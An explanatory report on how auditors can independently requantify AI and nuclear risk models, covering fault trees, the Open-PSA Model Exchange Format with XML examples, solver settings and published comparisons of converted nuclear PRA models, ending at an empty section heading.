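# Exchange Formats, Tool Dependence and Independent Requantification of AI Risk Models

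## What does an auditor have to repeat to check a risk number?

A quantitative risk model turns assumptions about how a harm could happen into a number, such as the probability of that harm in a given year. Nuclear engineers call this kind of modeling probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) or probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), and have written software for it since the 1970s. Researchers now build similar models for harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause or make worse. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the older techniques and sketches one possible arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risks of their own systems, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance.

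An auditor can check the developer's number by requantification, in which someone other than the model's author computes its results again. Nuclear analysts also use the verb more loosely. *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, advises analysts to "requantify" their own model after they change the probability of an event in it.

### Trees, networks and solvers

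A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an unwanted outcome, the top event, into combinations of simpler failures. OR gates and AND gates join these failures. An OR gate's output occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. The events at the bottom, which the tree does not break down further, are called basic events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its web definition *Fault tree*, puts the stopping point where failure-rate data exist for the component or human action. AI risk models often have no such point because, as Touzet and colleagues note, there is little historical data on AI, and expert judgement has to fill the gap.

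An event tree starts with an initiating event and moves forwards in time, branching at each later success or failure until every path reaches an outcome. The Commission's 2013 glossary of risk terms illustrates this with a parachute jump. The jump is the initiating event. The tree branches on whether the main chute works and, if it doesn't, on whether the reserve chute does. Two of the three paths end in a safe landing and one in a casualty. An analyst can then attach a fault tree to a branch, in this case to show how the reserve chute could fail (a broken rip cord, a tangled chute and so on).

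A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. The glossary's example is a reactor that loses its outside power supply, all its emergency diesel generators and its electric cooling pumps. Those three failures stop the cooling, but they are not a minimal cut set because the pumps can't run without outside power or the generators, so losing those two is already enough.

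A Bayesian network is a directed graph of uncertain variables. An arrow from one variable to another makes the first a parent of the second, and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its parents. For a variable with a finite number of states, that distribution is stored in a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of the parents' states. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents therefore needs eight rows. An AND or OR gate is equivalent to a table of only zeros and ones. A network can also use probabilities between zero and one, to represent causes that make an effect more likely but not certain.

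The solver, which nuclear analysts call a quantification engine, is the part of a program that computes results from a risk model. In *Enhancement Assessment Framework for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools*, Aras and Diaconeasa (2025) describe how it reads the model, generates the cut sets, and calculates risk measures either from those sets or directly from the model.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

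Consider an invented model of a cyber attack, with five basic events:

- C: an insider carries out the attack.
- A1: the attacker gets a working exploit from an AI model.
- A2: the attacker buys a working exploit on a market.
- B1: the attacker gains access by phishing.
- B2: the attacker gains access with bought credentials.

The attack succeeds if the insider acts, or if the attacker has both an exploit (from either source) and access (by either route). The five events are independent, and each has yearly probability p.

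There are five minimal cut sets: C; A1 and B1; A1 and B2; A2 and B1; A2 and B2. Weglian recommends checking the tree by looking through such a list for single points of failure, and for symmetry where the system has it. Here C is the single point of failure, and each exploit pairs with each route of access, so a missing pair would be easy to notice. It would be harder to notice in a model with thousands of cut sets.

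The exact answer takes three steps. The attacker has no exploit with probability (1 − p)², and so has at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². The same holds for access. The two are independent, so the attacker has both with probability (2p − p²)². The attack then succeeds either because the insider acts, or because the insider does not act and the outside attacker has everything needed:

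P(attack succeeds) = p + (1 − p)(2p − p²)²

At p = 0.2, the term 2p − p² is 0.36, its square is 0.1296, and the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1296 = 0.30368.

The notation makes no difference to this result. An event tree branches first on whether the insider acts (0.2, in which case the attack succeeds), then on whether the attacker has an exploit (0.36), then on whether the attacker has access (0.36). The two successful paths have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.10368, which add up to 0.30368. The equivalent Bayesian network has five parentless variables, one variable for "exploit" and one for "access", each with the table 0, 1, 1, 1, and a last variable for success. An exact solver also gives 0.30368 for this network.

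### What the number depends on

A reported risk figure depends on the model's logic, its inputs, the solver and the settings. An auditor who gets a different figure has to work out which of these caused the difference.

The logic consists of the events, the way the gates join them, and assumptions that the gates don't show, such as the independence of the five events. The inputs are the probabilities. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) stresses that quantitative results depend heavily on the failure models of the basic events, which the analyst defines separately from the tree's structure. Two analysts can agree on every gate in the attack model and still get very different results, since p = 0.1 gives 0.13249 and p = 0.3 gives 0.48207.

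The solver matters because many programs approximate the answer from the cut sets instead of computing it exactly. Settings are the choices a user makes when running the solver. One is the cutoff, the probability below which the solver discards cut sets to save time. In the attack model at p = 0.2, each pair has probability 0.04, so a cutoff of 0.05 would remove all four pairs and leave only the insider. Another setting is the number of draws in Monte Carlo sampling, in which the solver draws many random cases and counts the successes. With 10,000 draws, the standard error on the attack model is about 0.0046, so two correct runs will usually differ in the third decimal place and sometimes in the second.

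Reports of risk results do not always record such details. The Open-PSA Initiative, which set out to write common standards for nuclear risk software, gives a checklist in the *Report Layer* chapter of its format specification. It includes the software and its version, the mathematical definition of the quantity calculated, the approximations, the cutoffs, and whether the program applied recovery rules. A recovery rule edits the cut sets after the solver has found them, for instance by deleting one or swapping one event for another. Weglian explains that this is sometimes easier than putting the same feature into the tree. Recovery rules are awkward to classify because they are in substance part of the logic, but an auditor who reads only the tree will not find them.

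### Four levels of requantification

Scientists also have to check other people's calculations, but they don't agree on what to call it. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) found that some fields say "reproduce" for running the original data and code again and "replicate" for a new study with new data, some use the two words the opposite way round, and others make no distinction. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (Benureau and Rougier, 2017) uses an ordered set of five terms for scientific programs. Four plainer verbs are enough for risk models.

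| Level | What the auditor starts from | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The developer's file and the developer's tool | Only the person running it |
| Transfer | The developer's file | The solver, and usually some settings |
| Rebuild | The developer's documents | The model, with inputs as documented |
| Re-estimate | The documents, plus other experts or data | The model and its inputs |

A rerun can find a misreported result. Suppose a developer's file has p = 0.2, but the published report gives 0.13249, the answer for p = 0.1, because someone updated the inputs and not the report. A rerun would expose the error in minutes. Published research often fails this test. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had independent teams work through 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. The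 teams could reproduce the results 85% of the time. The failures came from missing code or data, code that would not run, and inconsistent output. Brodeur and colleagues call their sample highly selective and say the rate may be an upper bound.

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for a broader sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Only 24% had data available. Of the 143 papers the team could assess, 53.6% were precisely reproducible and 73.5% were at least approximately so. These percentages describe statistical papers and should not be applied to risk models. But no journal editor insists on a complete package for an AI developer's internal risk model, so there is no obvious reason to expect such models to be more reproducible.

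A rerun in the same tool cannot reveal a fault that the tool introduces, because the tool will introduce it again. Transferring the model to a second program can reveal such a fault. If that program reads the same gates and the same five probabilities and returns something other than 0.30368, then at least one of the two has a defect, uses an approximation, has different settings, or has misread the file. The auditor cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. Agreement does not prove the result correct either, since two programs that share an approximation will share its error. Aras and Diaconeasa describe the standard way to verify numerical code, which is to compare its output with highly accurate solutions. The attack model is small and has a known answer, so it can serve as such a benchmark for any solver that handles AND and OR gates.

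Suppose next that the developer believes a single criminal seller supplies both the exploits and the credentials, and has entered A2 and B2 in the file as one event. The documents list five separate events and omit the seller. The cut sets in the file are then C, the seller alone, and A1 with B1, and the result is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.3856, about 27% above the figure for five independent events. Rerunning the file gives 0.3856, and so does transferring it to an exact solver, because the file contains the assumption. An auditor who rebuilds the model from the documents gets 0.30368 and can trace the difference to the missing statement about the seller. The purpose of a rebuild is to find such undocumented assumptions. It holds the documents to an old standard in political science. Barba quotes Gary King's 1995 requirement that a third party could replicate the results "without any additional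 information from the author".

The statistician David Donoho and his colleagues argued in a 2009 article, which Barba discusses, that rewriting the software from scratch is a poor test of a computed result, because when the two answers differ, nobody can find out why without comparing the code and data in detail. This seems right, so an auditor who rebuilds a model also needs the original file, preferably unopened until the rebuilt model has produced its number. Some of the difference may also come from the auditor's own choices where the documents allow more than one. When Brodeur and colleagues' teams deliberately made other reasonable analytical choices on the same data, only 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, though no one had necessarily made a mistake.

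A re-estimate also changes the inputs, and shows how much the result depends on who supplied them. If a new panel of experts puts the chance of an exploit from an AI model (A1) at 0.5 and leaves the other four events at 0.2, the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.30368 to 0.3728. Evidence from actual AI risk modelling suggests that shifts can be much larger. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates on one of their nine attack models, in two rounds with a discussion between them. The experts' estimates of how much AI would help attackers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than for probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. Language models playing the part of experts gave a lower total risk than the humans did.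 A spread like this belongs next to the headline figure, because it is not an error that someone could correct. A developer who consulted only one panel cannot know how wide the spread is.

Even a re-estimate only compares one calculation with another. Aras and Diaconeasa distinguish verification, which checks whether the code and the numerical solution are correct, from model validation, which compares the model with experimental data. A rerun, a transfer, a rebuild and a re-estimate could all return 0.30368 even if half of such attacks actually succeed. For rare or unprecedented harms, there may be almost no data to validate against, which makes these checks on the calculation more valuable.

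### Why a second tool

Of the four levels, transfer depends most on the software, because one program must read what another has written. The nuclear industry has worked on this problem for years. The Open-PSA Initiative's founding statement listed several concerns about large safety models, including the quality assurance of calculations, "unfounded reliance on numerical approximations and truncation", and the difficulty of moving a model between programs. Models were hard to move because analysts had used so many features specific to one program that another could not simply solve the same model.

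The Open-PSA Initiative proposed an exchange format, a published file format meant to carry a model between programs without changing its meaning. It gave two main reasons. Analysts could cross-check calculations by running the same model in several solvers, and users would depend less on any single product because they could switch solvers without rewriting the model. The specification requires all correct implementations to interpret a model the same way, but it accepts that results may still differ somewhat if the programs use different calculation methods. An auditor can therefore take the logic and inputs from a shared file but still has to choose the solver and its settings.

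## What does an Open-PSA file contain?

The Open-PSA Model Exchange Format is a specification for writing fault trees and event trees as text files. The initiative behind it began in 2007, and Steven Epstein and Antoine Rauzy wrote draft 2.0d in 2008. Programs could already share fault trees in older formats such as SETS. But as *Validation of the Open PSA Model Exchange Format* explains, no common format covered the probability distributions of basic events, recovery rules, event trees or calculation results.

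The Open-PSA Initiative now keeps the text in a public GitHub repository, where outsiders can propose changes and a second editor reviews them. The online edition, *The Open-PSA Model Exchange Format* (Open-PSA Initiative, 2017), is version 2.0, last updated on 4 October 2017. The format is still in use. Aras and Diaconeasa cite a solver that needs its models in Open-PSA files, and NC State University has a tool that writes such files to study shortages of medicines and nuclear supplies. Some newer work has moved to a different format with nearly the same name. OpenPRA, an open-source risk platform, defines its own "model exchange format" in JSON, another text notation, and its December release (OpenPRA, 2025) included work on a draft schema. If a developer offers an auditor "the MEF file", it could therefore be in either format.

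The Open-PSA Initiative's *Introduction* sorts the contents of a model into layers. The stochastic layer holds probabilities, and the fault tree layer holds gates and events. A meta-logical layer holds common causes and recovery rules, and the event tree layer sits on top of these. A report layer, for results, is somewhat separate.

### The attack model as a file

Open-PSA files use XML, a notation that marks each piece of text with nested tags. The five-event attack model, with every probability at 0.2, looks like this:

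```xml
<?xml version="1.0" ?>
<!DOCTYPE opsa-mef>
<opsa-mef>
  <define-fault-tree name="cyber-attack">
    <define-gate name="attack">
      <or>
        <basic-event name="C"/>
        <gate name="outsider"/>
      </or>
    </define-gate>
    <define-gate name="outsider">
      <and>
        <gate name="exploit"/>
        <gate name="access"/>
      </and>
    </define-gate>
    <define-gate name="exploit">
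      <or>
        <basic-event name="A1"/>
        <basic-event name="A2"/>
      </or>
    </define-gate>
    <define-gate name="access">
      <or>
        <basic-event name="B1"/>
        <basic-event name="B2"/>
      </or>
    </define-gate>
  </define-fault-tree>
  <model-data>
    <define-basic-event name="C">
      <label>An insider carries out the attack</label>
      <float value="0.2"/>
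    </define-basic-event>
    <define-basic-event name="A1"><float value="0.2"/></define-basic-event>
    <define-basic-event name="A2"><float value="0.2"/></define-basic-event>
    <define-basic-event name="B1"><float value="0.2"/></define-basic-event>
    <define-basic-event name="B2"><float value="0.2"/></define-basic-event>
  </model-data>
</opsa-mef>
```

The first two lines identify the file type, and the `opsa-mef` tag encloses the whole model. A tag that starts with `define-` introduces something, and the same tag without `define-` refers to it. A1 therefore appears twice, once as an input to the exploit gate and once where it gets its probability. Because no tag marks the top event, a program finds it by looking for a gate that no other gate uses, which here is `attack`.

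The `model-data` block keeps the inputs separate from the logic. The format also allows basic events to be defined inside the fault tree, but keeping them separate makes it easier for an auditor to re-estimate the model by replacing this one block. The `label` is free text for human readers.

The specification includes a schema, a set of grammar rules that a program can use to check that every tag is in a permitted place. A file can pass this check and still have serious problems. According to the Open-PSA Initiative's *Fault Tree Layer*, programs need a separate check for loops, in which a gate depends on itself. A valid file can also lack probabilities, as the chapter's first sample does. If a file defines the same event twice, the program should issue a warning and use the last definition. So a leftover line at the bottom of the attack file that sets A1 to 0.5 would raise the result from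 0.30368 to 0.3728, and the only sign would be a warning that the user may not read.

The chapter recommends plain identifiers without spaces, full stops or slashes, and warns that some old tools treat capital and small letters as the same. If a model has events called A1 and a1, such a tool might lose one of them.

### Probabilities from rates and times

In the file above, each probability is a bare number. The stochastic layer also lets an analyst write a probability as a formula. Suppose the attacker has a third way in, because the company's firewall might fail during the year. The firewall fails at a constant rate of 0.00001 per hour, and the mission time, the period over which it has to work, is 8,760 hours. The analyst adds a line for B3 to the `access` gate and puts these definitions in the data block:

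```xml
<define-parameter name="failure-rate">
  <label>Firewall failures per hour</label>
  <float value="1.0e-5"/>
</define-parameter>
<define-parameter name="mission-time">
  <label>Hours in a year</label>
  <float value="8760"/>
</define-parameter>
<define-basic-event name="B3">
  <label>The firewall fails and leaves a way in</label>
  <exponential>
    <parameter name="failure-rate"/>
    <parameter name="mission-time"/>
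  </exponential>
</define-basic-event>
```

The `exponential` element stands for the formula 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate and t the time. Here λt is 0.0876, so B3 has probability 0.0839. The chance that the attacker gets access rises from 0.36 to 0.4137, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 0.3191.

An auditor who reads this file can see where 0.0839 came from and also a weakness in the model. If someone doubles the mission time to cover two years, only B3 will change, and the other five events will keep their yearly values. A label also doesn't prevent errors in the units. If someone entered a mission time of 1, meaning one year, B3 would have probability 0.00001 and the result would return to 0.30368, as if the firewall could not fail.

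A parameter can have its own probability distribution when the analyst is unsure of its value. The result then depends on whether several events share one parameter. In the five-event example, suppose the developer thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. If all five events refer to a single parameter, each random draw gives them all the same value, and the result is 0.13249 half the time and 0.48207 the other half. The mean is 0.3073 and the standard deviation is 0.175. If each event has its own parameter, the five values vary independently, and high values partly offset low ones. The mean is 0.30368 and the standard deviation is only 0.099.

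A developer can use one shared parameter if the uncertainty is about attackers in general, or five parameters if the uncertainties about the five events are unrelated. Most expert estimates probably fall somewhere in between, since an expert who is too optimistic about one step is likely to be too optimistic about the next. The format has no direct way to express this partial correlation. The Open-PSA Initiative's *Anatomy of the Model Exchange Format* lists parameters, expressions and containers in the stochastic layer, but no correlation between parameters. An analyst can get a similar effect by multiplying each event's own parameter by a common uncertain factor. A developer whose software stores a correlation of 0.6 would have to translate it into something like that and document the translation.

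### Common causes and edits to cut sets

The meta-logical layer deals with dependence between events. A common cause group is a set of basic events that are not statistically independent. The format offers several models for such groups. Each model splits every event in the group into independent parts, some of which are shared with other events in the group.

In the earlier example of the criminal seller, merging the two purchases, A2 and B2, into one event gave the attack a probability of 0.3856. A common cause group can express a weaker link. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each event's probability belongs to the shared cause and the rest to the event alone. With β = 0.5, the shared cause, the seller, has probability 0.1, and each purchase has another 0.1 that doesn't involve the seller. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.3364. Setting β to 0 gives the earlier 0.30368,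 and setting it to 1 gives 0.3856. A reader can see from the group in the file that the developer assumed a dependence, and how strong it is.

The same layer contains substitutions, which is the format's general term for delete terms, recovery rules and exchange events. A delete term rules out a combination of events, for instance because the plant's operating rules forbid having two pumps out of service at the same time. It amounts to a logical statement ("not both"), so a solver can add it to the model before solving begins. An exchange event replaces one event with another in the finished cut sets when some condition holds, and giving such an edit a fixed meaning is much harder.

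The specification doesn't set the order in which programs apply such edits. Suppose one exchange rule replaces B1 with D in any cut set that contains A1, and another replaces D with E under the same condition. A program that starts with A1 and B1 ends with A1 and E if it applies the rules in this order, but with A1 and D if it reverses them. SCRAM is an open-source solver that reads Open-PSA files, and its documentation page *Substitutions* lists extra restrictions to prevent this. For example, SCRAM rejects a model in which one exchange rule produces an event that another would replace. It also applies exchange rules only to minimal cut sets, and not in its exact probability calculations, so a developer who relies on these rules can't get an exact answer from SCRAM to compare with the approximate one.

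The specification itself advises against exchange events where an analyst could use instructions in an event tree instead.

### Why an event tree is a program

Fault trees were easier to define in the format because analysts already agreed on how to read them. The Open-PSA Initiative's *Event Tree Layer* describes event trees as "much more delicate to handle" because they had no common interpretation.

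The simplest reading treats each path as a logical formula. The path on which an outside attacker gets an exploit but no access means "not C, and exploit, and not access", with probability 0.8 × 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.18432. But some programs can ignore success branches, here the "no access" part, and would then return 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288 for the same path. Some analysts have built models that depend on success branches being ignored.

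In nuclear models, the meaning of a branch can also depend on what happened before it. One event tree may serve several initiating events. An analyst may switch part of a fault tree on or off partway along a path by setting a house event, a constant that is either true or false. A fork may have more than two branches, and it may use a number that multiplies the path's probability instead of a fault tree.

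The format handles this by treating the event tree as a small program. The solver follows each path from left to right and carries out the instructions on it. `collect-formula` adds a fault tree, or its negation, to the formula for the path. `collect-expression` multiplies the probability of the path by a number. Instructions that begin with `set-` change a gate, an event or a parameter, and an if-then-else construct can make any of these instructions depend on the initiating event or on earlier branches. If the analyst wants the solver to skip a success branch, the file has a path that collects nothing there, so an auditor can tell a skipped branch from one that requires success.

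Suppose an attacker who has an exploit also becomes better at phishing, so that the probability of B1 rises to 0.4. If B1 takes its probability from a parameter called `phishing`, the branch for access could contain these two instructions:

```xml
<set-parameter name="phishing"> <float value="0.4"/> </set-parameter>
<collect-formula> <gate name="access"/> </collect-formula>
```

The probability of access becomes 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, and that of a successful attack becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 × 0.52 = 0.34976. If the two lines are swapped, the solver collects the access gate while phishing is still at 0.2, and the result is 0.30368 again. A drawing of the event tree would look the same in both cases, so an auditor who received only the drawing could not know which model the developer had solved. The rule about walking from left to right also has an exception, since a `direction` setting can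 make a change apply backwards. The chapter says to use it "with much care".

### Same reading, different numbers

The specification's soundness requirement allows correct programs to differ in their results but not in how they interpret a model. For the attack file, interpretation means turning the tags into the formula "C, or (A1 or A2) and (B1 or B2)", with a probability for each of the five events. Each event either happens or doesn't, which makes 32 combinations, and correct programs must agree on which 25 of them make the attack succeed. A program may then compute the exact probability of the attack succeeding or approximate it from the cut sets.

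An auditor can partly test a program's reading of the file in isolation. With every probability set to 0.5, all 32 combinations are equally likely, and an exact solver should return 25/32, or 0.78125. A different answer means that the program has misread the file or isn't exact. The test would miss a misreading that still left 25 successful combinations. For larger models, comparing complete lists of minimal cut sets is more practical, if both programs can produce them without a cutoff.

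The specification does not fully meet its own requirement. The order of exchange events is one gap, and the fault tree chapter has another. The format includes NAND gates, whose output is true unless all the inputs are true. The chapter defines NAND only for two inputs, on the grounds that the operation is associative, meaning that the grouping of inputs makes no difference. AND and OR are associative, but NAND and NOR are not, and the schema allows either of these gates to have any number of inputs. If three independent inputs each have probability 0.2, the probability that they are not all true is 1 − 0.008 = 0.992. A programmer who followed the chapter literally would apply NAND to the first two inputs, then to that result and the third, and get 1 − 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.808. Few risk models have three-input NAND gates, so this may never have caused harm, and a developer can avoid the problem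 by writing an AND gate inside a NOT.

Incomplete programs are probably a bigger practical risk. According to the *Introduction*, one advantage of XML is that a tool can pick out the parts of a file it supports and ignore the rest. This is convenient for programmers but dangerous for auditors, who might not know that a tool doesn't implement the whole format correctly. A tool that ignored the common cause group for the criminal seller, and treated the two purchases as independent, would return 0.30368 instead of 0.3364. The specification also lets developers add their own constructs if they identify them clearly and publish their meaning.

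### What the report layer records

Two programs can interpret a model the same way and still produce different results, so an auditor also needs to know how the developer's program did the calculation. The report layer is meant to provide this information, and is the least strictly specified part of the format. The Open-PSA Initiative considers it almost impossible to standardise all results, and probably undesirable, because programs differ so much and new methods keep appearing. Instead, it offers a checklist and standard tags for minimal cut sets, statistical measures and curves.

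Besides the software, approximations and cutoffs, the checklist covers any simplification of the model before solving, the treatment of success branches, warnings, limits on the number of cut sets, and the need for any secondary software. It also includes the number of gates and events in the model, which gives the auditor a quick first check. If the developer reports four gates and five basic events but the auditor's program has loaded only four of each, an error occurred before any calculation began.

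A report can also list the cut sets. If a developer reports 0.2 for the attack model and the list contains only the insider, the auditor can guess that a cutoff removed the other four, whereas 0.2 alone would be hard to explain. For uncertain inputs, the format has tags for the mean, standard deviation, confidence range and quantiles. Nearly all of these fields are optional, so a results file can follow the schema and still omit what an auditor most needs.

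SCRAM can read the settings for a run from a separate configuration file. When starting the program, the user can also choose among three algorithms for finding cut sets. The manual describes a switch, marked unsafe, that permits external libraries, and a model that depends on such a library is incomplete without it.

### What AI risk models need

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the international standard for fault tree analysis, books on Bayesian networks, and a guide to the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. An Open-PSA file suits fault trees better than it suits Bayesian networks or the Delphi technique.

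Open-PSA has no specific tag for expert rationales. An analyst can put them in labels or in attributes, which are name-value pairs that the analyst defines. For example, a label could read "Expert 3, second round, expects better phishing filters by 2027". This usefully keeps the text with the event, but the format has no standard way to record which expert gave which estimate, so another program can do little with the note except display it.

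Variables with more than two states are awkward to encode. Forks in an event tree can have several named branches, but a basic event is either true or false. Suppose attackers are low-skilled with probability 0.5, medium-skilled with 0.3 and highly skilled with 0.2. Three independent basic events with these probabilities would be wrong, because the attacker would have no skill level in 28% of cases and more than one in 25%. A correct encoding uses two independent events, "high", with probability 0.2, and "medium if not high", with probability 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The attacker is low-skilled if neither occurs. This works in a solver that handles NOT gates, as SCRAM does, but the file no longer contains the experts' 0.3.

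An Open-PSA file also has no standard field for amounts of harm, such as dollars lost or people hurt. A "consequence" in the file is a named pair of an initiating event and an end state. The experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted on AI-assisted cyber attacks estimated numbers of attackers and sizes of damage as well as probabilities. A developer could put the attack path in an Open-PSA file but would have to record the damage elsewhere. The format also lacks gates whose output depends on the order of their inputs, which the specification mentions only as something to add later.

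Analysts can also use a Bayesian network to reason backwards from an observation to its causes, but the Open-PSA format has no element for an observation. Suppose an attack has succeeded and an investigator wants to know how likely it is that the attacker got a working exploit from an AI model (event A1). The investigator can work this out by hand from the file. If A1 is certain, the probability of a successful attack is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.488. Multiplying this by the original probability of A1 (0.2) and dividing by the original probability of a successful attack (0.30368) gives 0.321, so the observation raises the probability of A1 from 20% to about 32%. For one event, this takes two runs and a short calculation. An AI developer who has updated dozens of variables using incident reports would have to calculate the new probabilities in other software and enter them in the file, and the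 auditor would see those probabilities without the evidence behind them.

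## Can working fault-tree models be moved between tools?

Nuclear analysts have moved plant models from one program to another several times. Where they published figures for both programs, the main result usually differed by less than 1%. For these transfers, engineers wrote a converter for one pair of programs and did part of the work by hand, rather than using the Open-PSA format. That format has had fewer tests, and the paper on the largest one gives no risk figures.

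### The Brunsbüttel project

That test took place around 2010, in a project that more than ten European and American organisations supported. Epstein, Reinhart and Rauzy describe it in *Validation Project for the Open-PSA Model Exchange using RiskSpectrum® and CAFTA®*. The main test case was a model of the German nuclear plant at Brunsbüttel, covering accidents up to damage to the reactor core. Scandpower, the developer of the risk program RiskSpectrum, wrote a translator that exported the model to an Open-PSA file and imported it back. The project also produced a translator for CAFTA, the program that most US plant operators prefer.

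Epstein and colleagues call the results "completely successful" but estimate that the project achieved its fundamental goal "to about 85%". The success was in completing a list of tasks, such as writing the translators and trying them on Brunsbüttel, while the fundamental goal was for a model to keep the same meaning in every program that reads it. They explain only that the remaining 15% may be harder to achieve, and that part of it is keeping the format up to date as a "living tool". They don't list any features that failed to transfer or give Brunsbüttel's risk figure before and after the transfer. The 85% therefore looks like an informal judgement of progress rather than a measure of numerical agreement.

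Exporting a model and importing it back into the same program is also a weak test, because a translator can make the same mistake in both directions. Suppose a faulty exporter swaps the AND and OR gates in the five-event attack model, and the importer swaps them back. The model comes back intact and still gives 0.30368. But any other program that reads the file gets 0.01568, because an attack in the file needs the insider plus either both exploits or both routes of access.

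Only a second program can catch this kind of error. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, checked the format with its own program, ASTRA. Epstein and colleagues count this as independent validation but don't report which models ASTRA solved or how closely the answers agreed.

### Four comparisons with numbers

Later studies compared programs directly. *Dynamic and Classic PSA Plant Model Comparison for a Plant Internal Flooding* (Berchtold and Eraerds, 2023) moved a RiskSpectrum model to SAPHIRE, the program that Idaho National Laboratory develops for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *The CAFTA Conversion Methodology from SAREX PSA Model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) converted a model of the Korean APR1400 reactor from SAREX, a Korean program, to CAFTA. *Automated PSA Platform Conversion* (Trull, Tanaka and Komori, 2024) converted a utility's model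 to CAFTA from an unnamed program. *Comparative Analysis of PSA Workflows in SAPHIRE and AIMS-PSA* (Lee and Kim, 2026) built the same model in SAPHIRE and in AIMS-PSA, another Korean program, instead of transferring a file.

| Study | Programs | Result compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berchtold and Eraerds | RiskSpectrum to SAPHIRE | Probability that a leak floods the space around the reactor | None (0.00171 in both) |
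| Kim and colleagues | SAREX to CAFTA | Yearly frequency of core damage | About 0.5% |
| Trull and colleagues | Unnamed program to CAFTA | All results available from the original | None |
| Lee and Kim | SAPHIRE and AIMS-PSA | Frequency of losing all component cooling water | About 0.1% (2.120 and 2.123 per million years) |

The exact match in the flooding study is weaker evidence of a correct conversion than it looks, because one path through the event tree contributes 99.6% of the result. On that path, the control room staff fail to diagnose the leak, which has a probability of 0.0017. A converter could have lost most of the rest of the model and still produced almost the same total. Both programs also found the same minimal cut sets, which is better evidence that the model was converted correctly.

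Berchtold and Eraerds also ran an uncertainty analysis in each program, and here the means differ by 25% (0.00172 in RiskSpectrum and 0.00215 in SAPHIRE). They call the uncertainty results very similar and don't explain the gap. It may come from the translation, because the two programs define some probability distributions differently. It could also be due to chance. The distribution is so skewed that its mean is about eight times its median, so a few extreme draws can shift the mean a lot. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the standard error from 1,000 draws would be about a quarter of the mean.

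Kim and colleagues checked the cut sets more carefully. They ran CAFTA with the same cutoff as the original program so that the lists would be comparable, and CAFTA found all of the more than 17,000 original cut sets they reviewed. But those were only about 3% of the cut sets CAFTA produced, and the review did not look for extra ones. It could therefore have missed a conversion error that added spurious cut sets. Such an error would have raised the result, which did rise, though only by 0.5%.

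The original model in the study by Trull and colleagues was fairly simple and came with few results to compare. They say analysts usually accept a match better than 90–95% if they can justify the known differences. That justification matters because a program could drop a whole assumption about dependence and still pass the 90% threshold. For example, ignoring the common cause group for the criminal seller gives 0.30368 instead of 0.3364, a match of 90.3%.

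None of these conversions was fully automatic. The German team's software moved the fault trees, events and parameters, but the team had to move the event trees by hand. It also had to rewrite exchange events, which have no equivalent in SAPHIRE, as fault trees, and replace characters such as "@" that RiskSpectrum allows in names but SAPHIRE doesn't. Kim and colleagues rewrote the recovery rules and changed the model to replace files that switched parts of it on and off. According to Trull and colleagues, converting the bulk of the files typically takes about a month, and reorganising and troubleshooting take another one to three months. They spent three to four weeks, mostly on writing spreadsheet macros, and could then repeat the conversion within days.

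Lee and Kim found a difference between the tools that converting names and tags would not fix. In their model, the cooling water system needs electricity and the electrical system needs cooling water, which creates a loop in the logic. SAPHIRE stops with an error when it finds such a loop, so they had to break it first. AIMS-PSA solved the model as it was. The two programs therefore solved slightly different models, and the close agreement between their results suggests that breaking the loop did little harm in this case.

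Engineers can avoid some of this work by transferring only the cut sets and failure rates to another tool. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) did this with a spreadsheet file. An auditor who receives only this data can recalculate the probability but can't check the logic that produced the cut sets.

### Two programs that read the same format

Academic tools give a more direct test of Open-PSA, because several of them read it. *Reimplementing and Evaluating Static Fault Tree Analysis using BDDs* (Basgöze, 2022) timed the programs SCRAM, XFTA and Storm on 215 fault trees from five benchmark collections. SCRAM and XFTA officially support Open-PSA, while Storm uses an older text format called Galileo. Basgöze had to write a script to translate models for Storm and also to handle differences between SCRAM and XFTA. For example, SCRAM's keyword for the mission time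 is `system-mission-time`, while XFTA's is `mission-time`.

A program that misreads this value could give a very wrong answer. A component that fails at a constant rate of 0.0001 per hour has a failure probability of 1 − e^(−0.876), or 0.584, over a year of 8,760 hours, and 0.0001 over one hour. If a program didn't recognise the keyword and defaulted to a mission time of one hour, it would underestimate the one-year probability by a factor of more than 5,800.

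Basgöze doesn't report what either program does with the other's keyword, so there is no evidence that this has happened. If a program stops with an error, the auditor only loses some time. The danger is that a program skips the unknown tag and continues with a default value. An auditor can test for this by giving each program a file with only this component and checking whether it returns 0.584.

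Basgöze also found that the version of SCRAM in its official repository was no longer maintained and would not build without changes to its source code. Basgöze published a patch, along with the translation script, the models and the settings, so others can repeat the comparison. The study compares speed but doesn't report whether the three programs agreed on the probabilities.

### A file format that its owners had to discover

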